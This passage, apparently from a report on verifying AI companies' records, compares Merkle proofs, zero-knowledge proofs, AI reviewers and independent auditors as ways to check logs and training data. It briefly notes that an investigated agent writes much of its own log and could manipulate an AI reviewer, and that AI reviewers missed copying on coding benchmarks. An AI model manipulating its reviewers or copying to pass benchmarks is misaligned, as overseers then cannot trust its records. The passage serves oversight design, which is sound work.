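Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish everything, since logs can contain trade secrets, customers' data and unpublished research, and a training set contains far more of all three. But if a company publishes nothing, outsiders have to take its word. A Merkle proof lets the company reveal some of the messages, but the company chooses which ones.

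Zero-knowledge proofs also have limits. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that, in a standard theoretical model, no such proof can cover every calculation that consults an outside source, such as the web or a human expert. Such a proof becomes possible if the source signs each answer. Ordinary websites don't sign their pages in a form that can be passed on to a third party, so an agent that browses the web would need a trusted gateway to sign what it received. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) states that zero-knowledge proofs of training hide the data but generally reveal the training method, which may be a trade secret.

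Another proposal is to let an AI system read the confidential records and release only its verdict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this was one to four years away and warned that such a system would have to resist manipulation. Logs carry that risk because the agent under investigation wrote much of the text. AI reviewers also miss copying, as the coding benchmarks showed.

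For now, the most workable arrangement is probably for an independent auditor to read all the records under a confidentiality agreement. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the audit on an isolated computer that both sides trust, so that the data never leaves it. The company can publish the records' fingerprints and the prompts its staff wrote, which are short and matter most, and keep the rest private. If a critic doubts the auditor's conclusion, a second auditor can use the published fingerprints to confirm they have received the same records.
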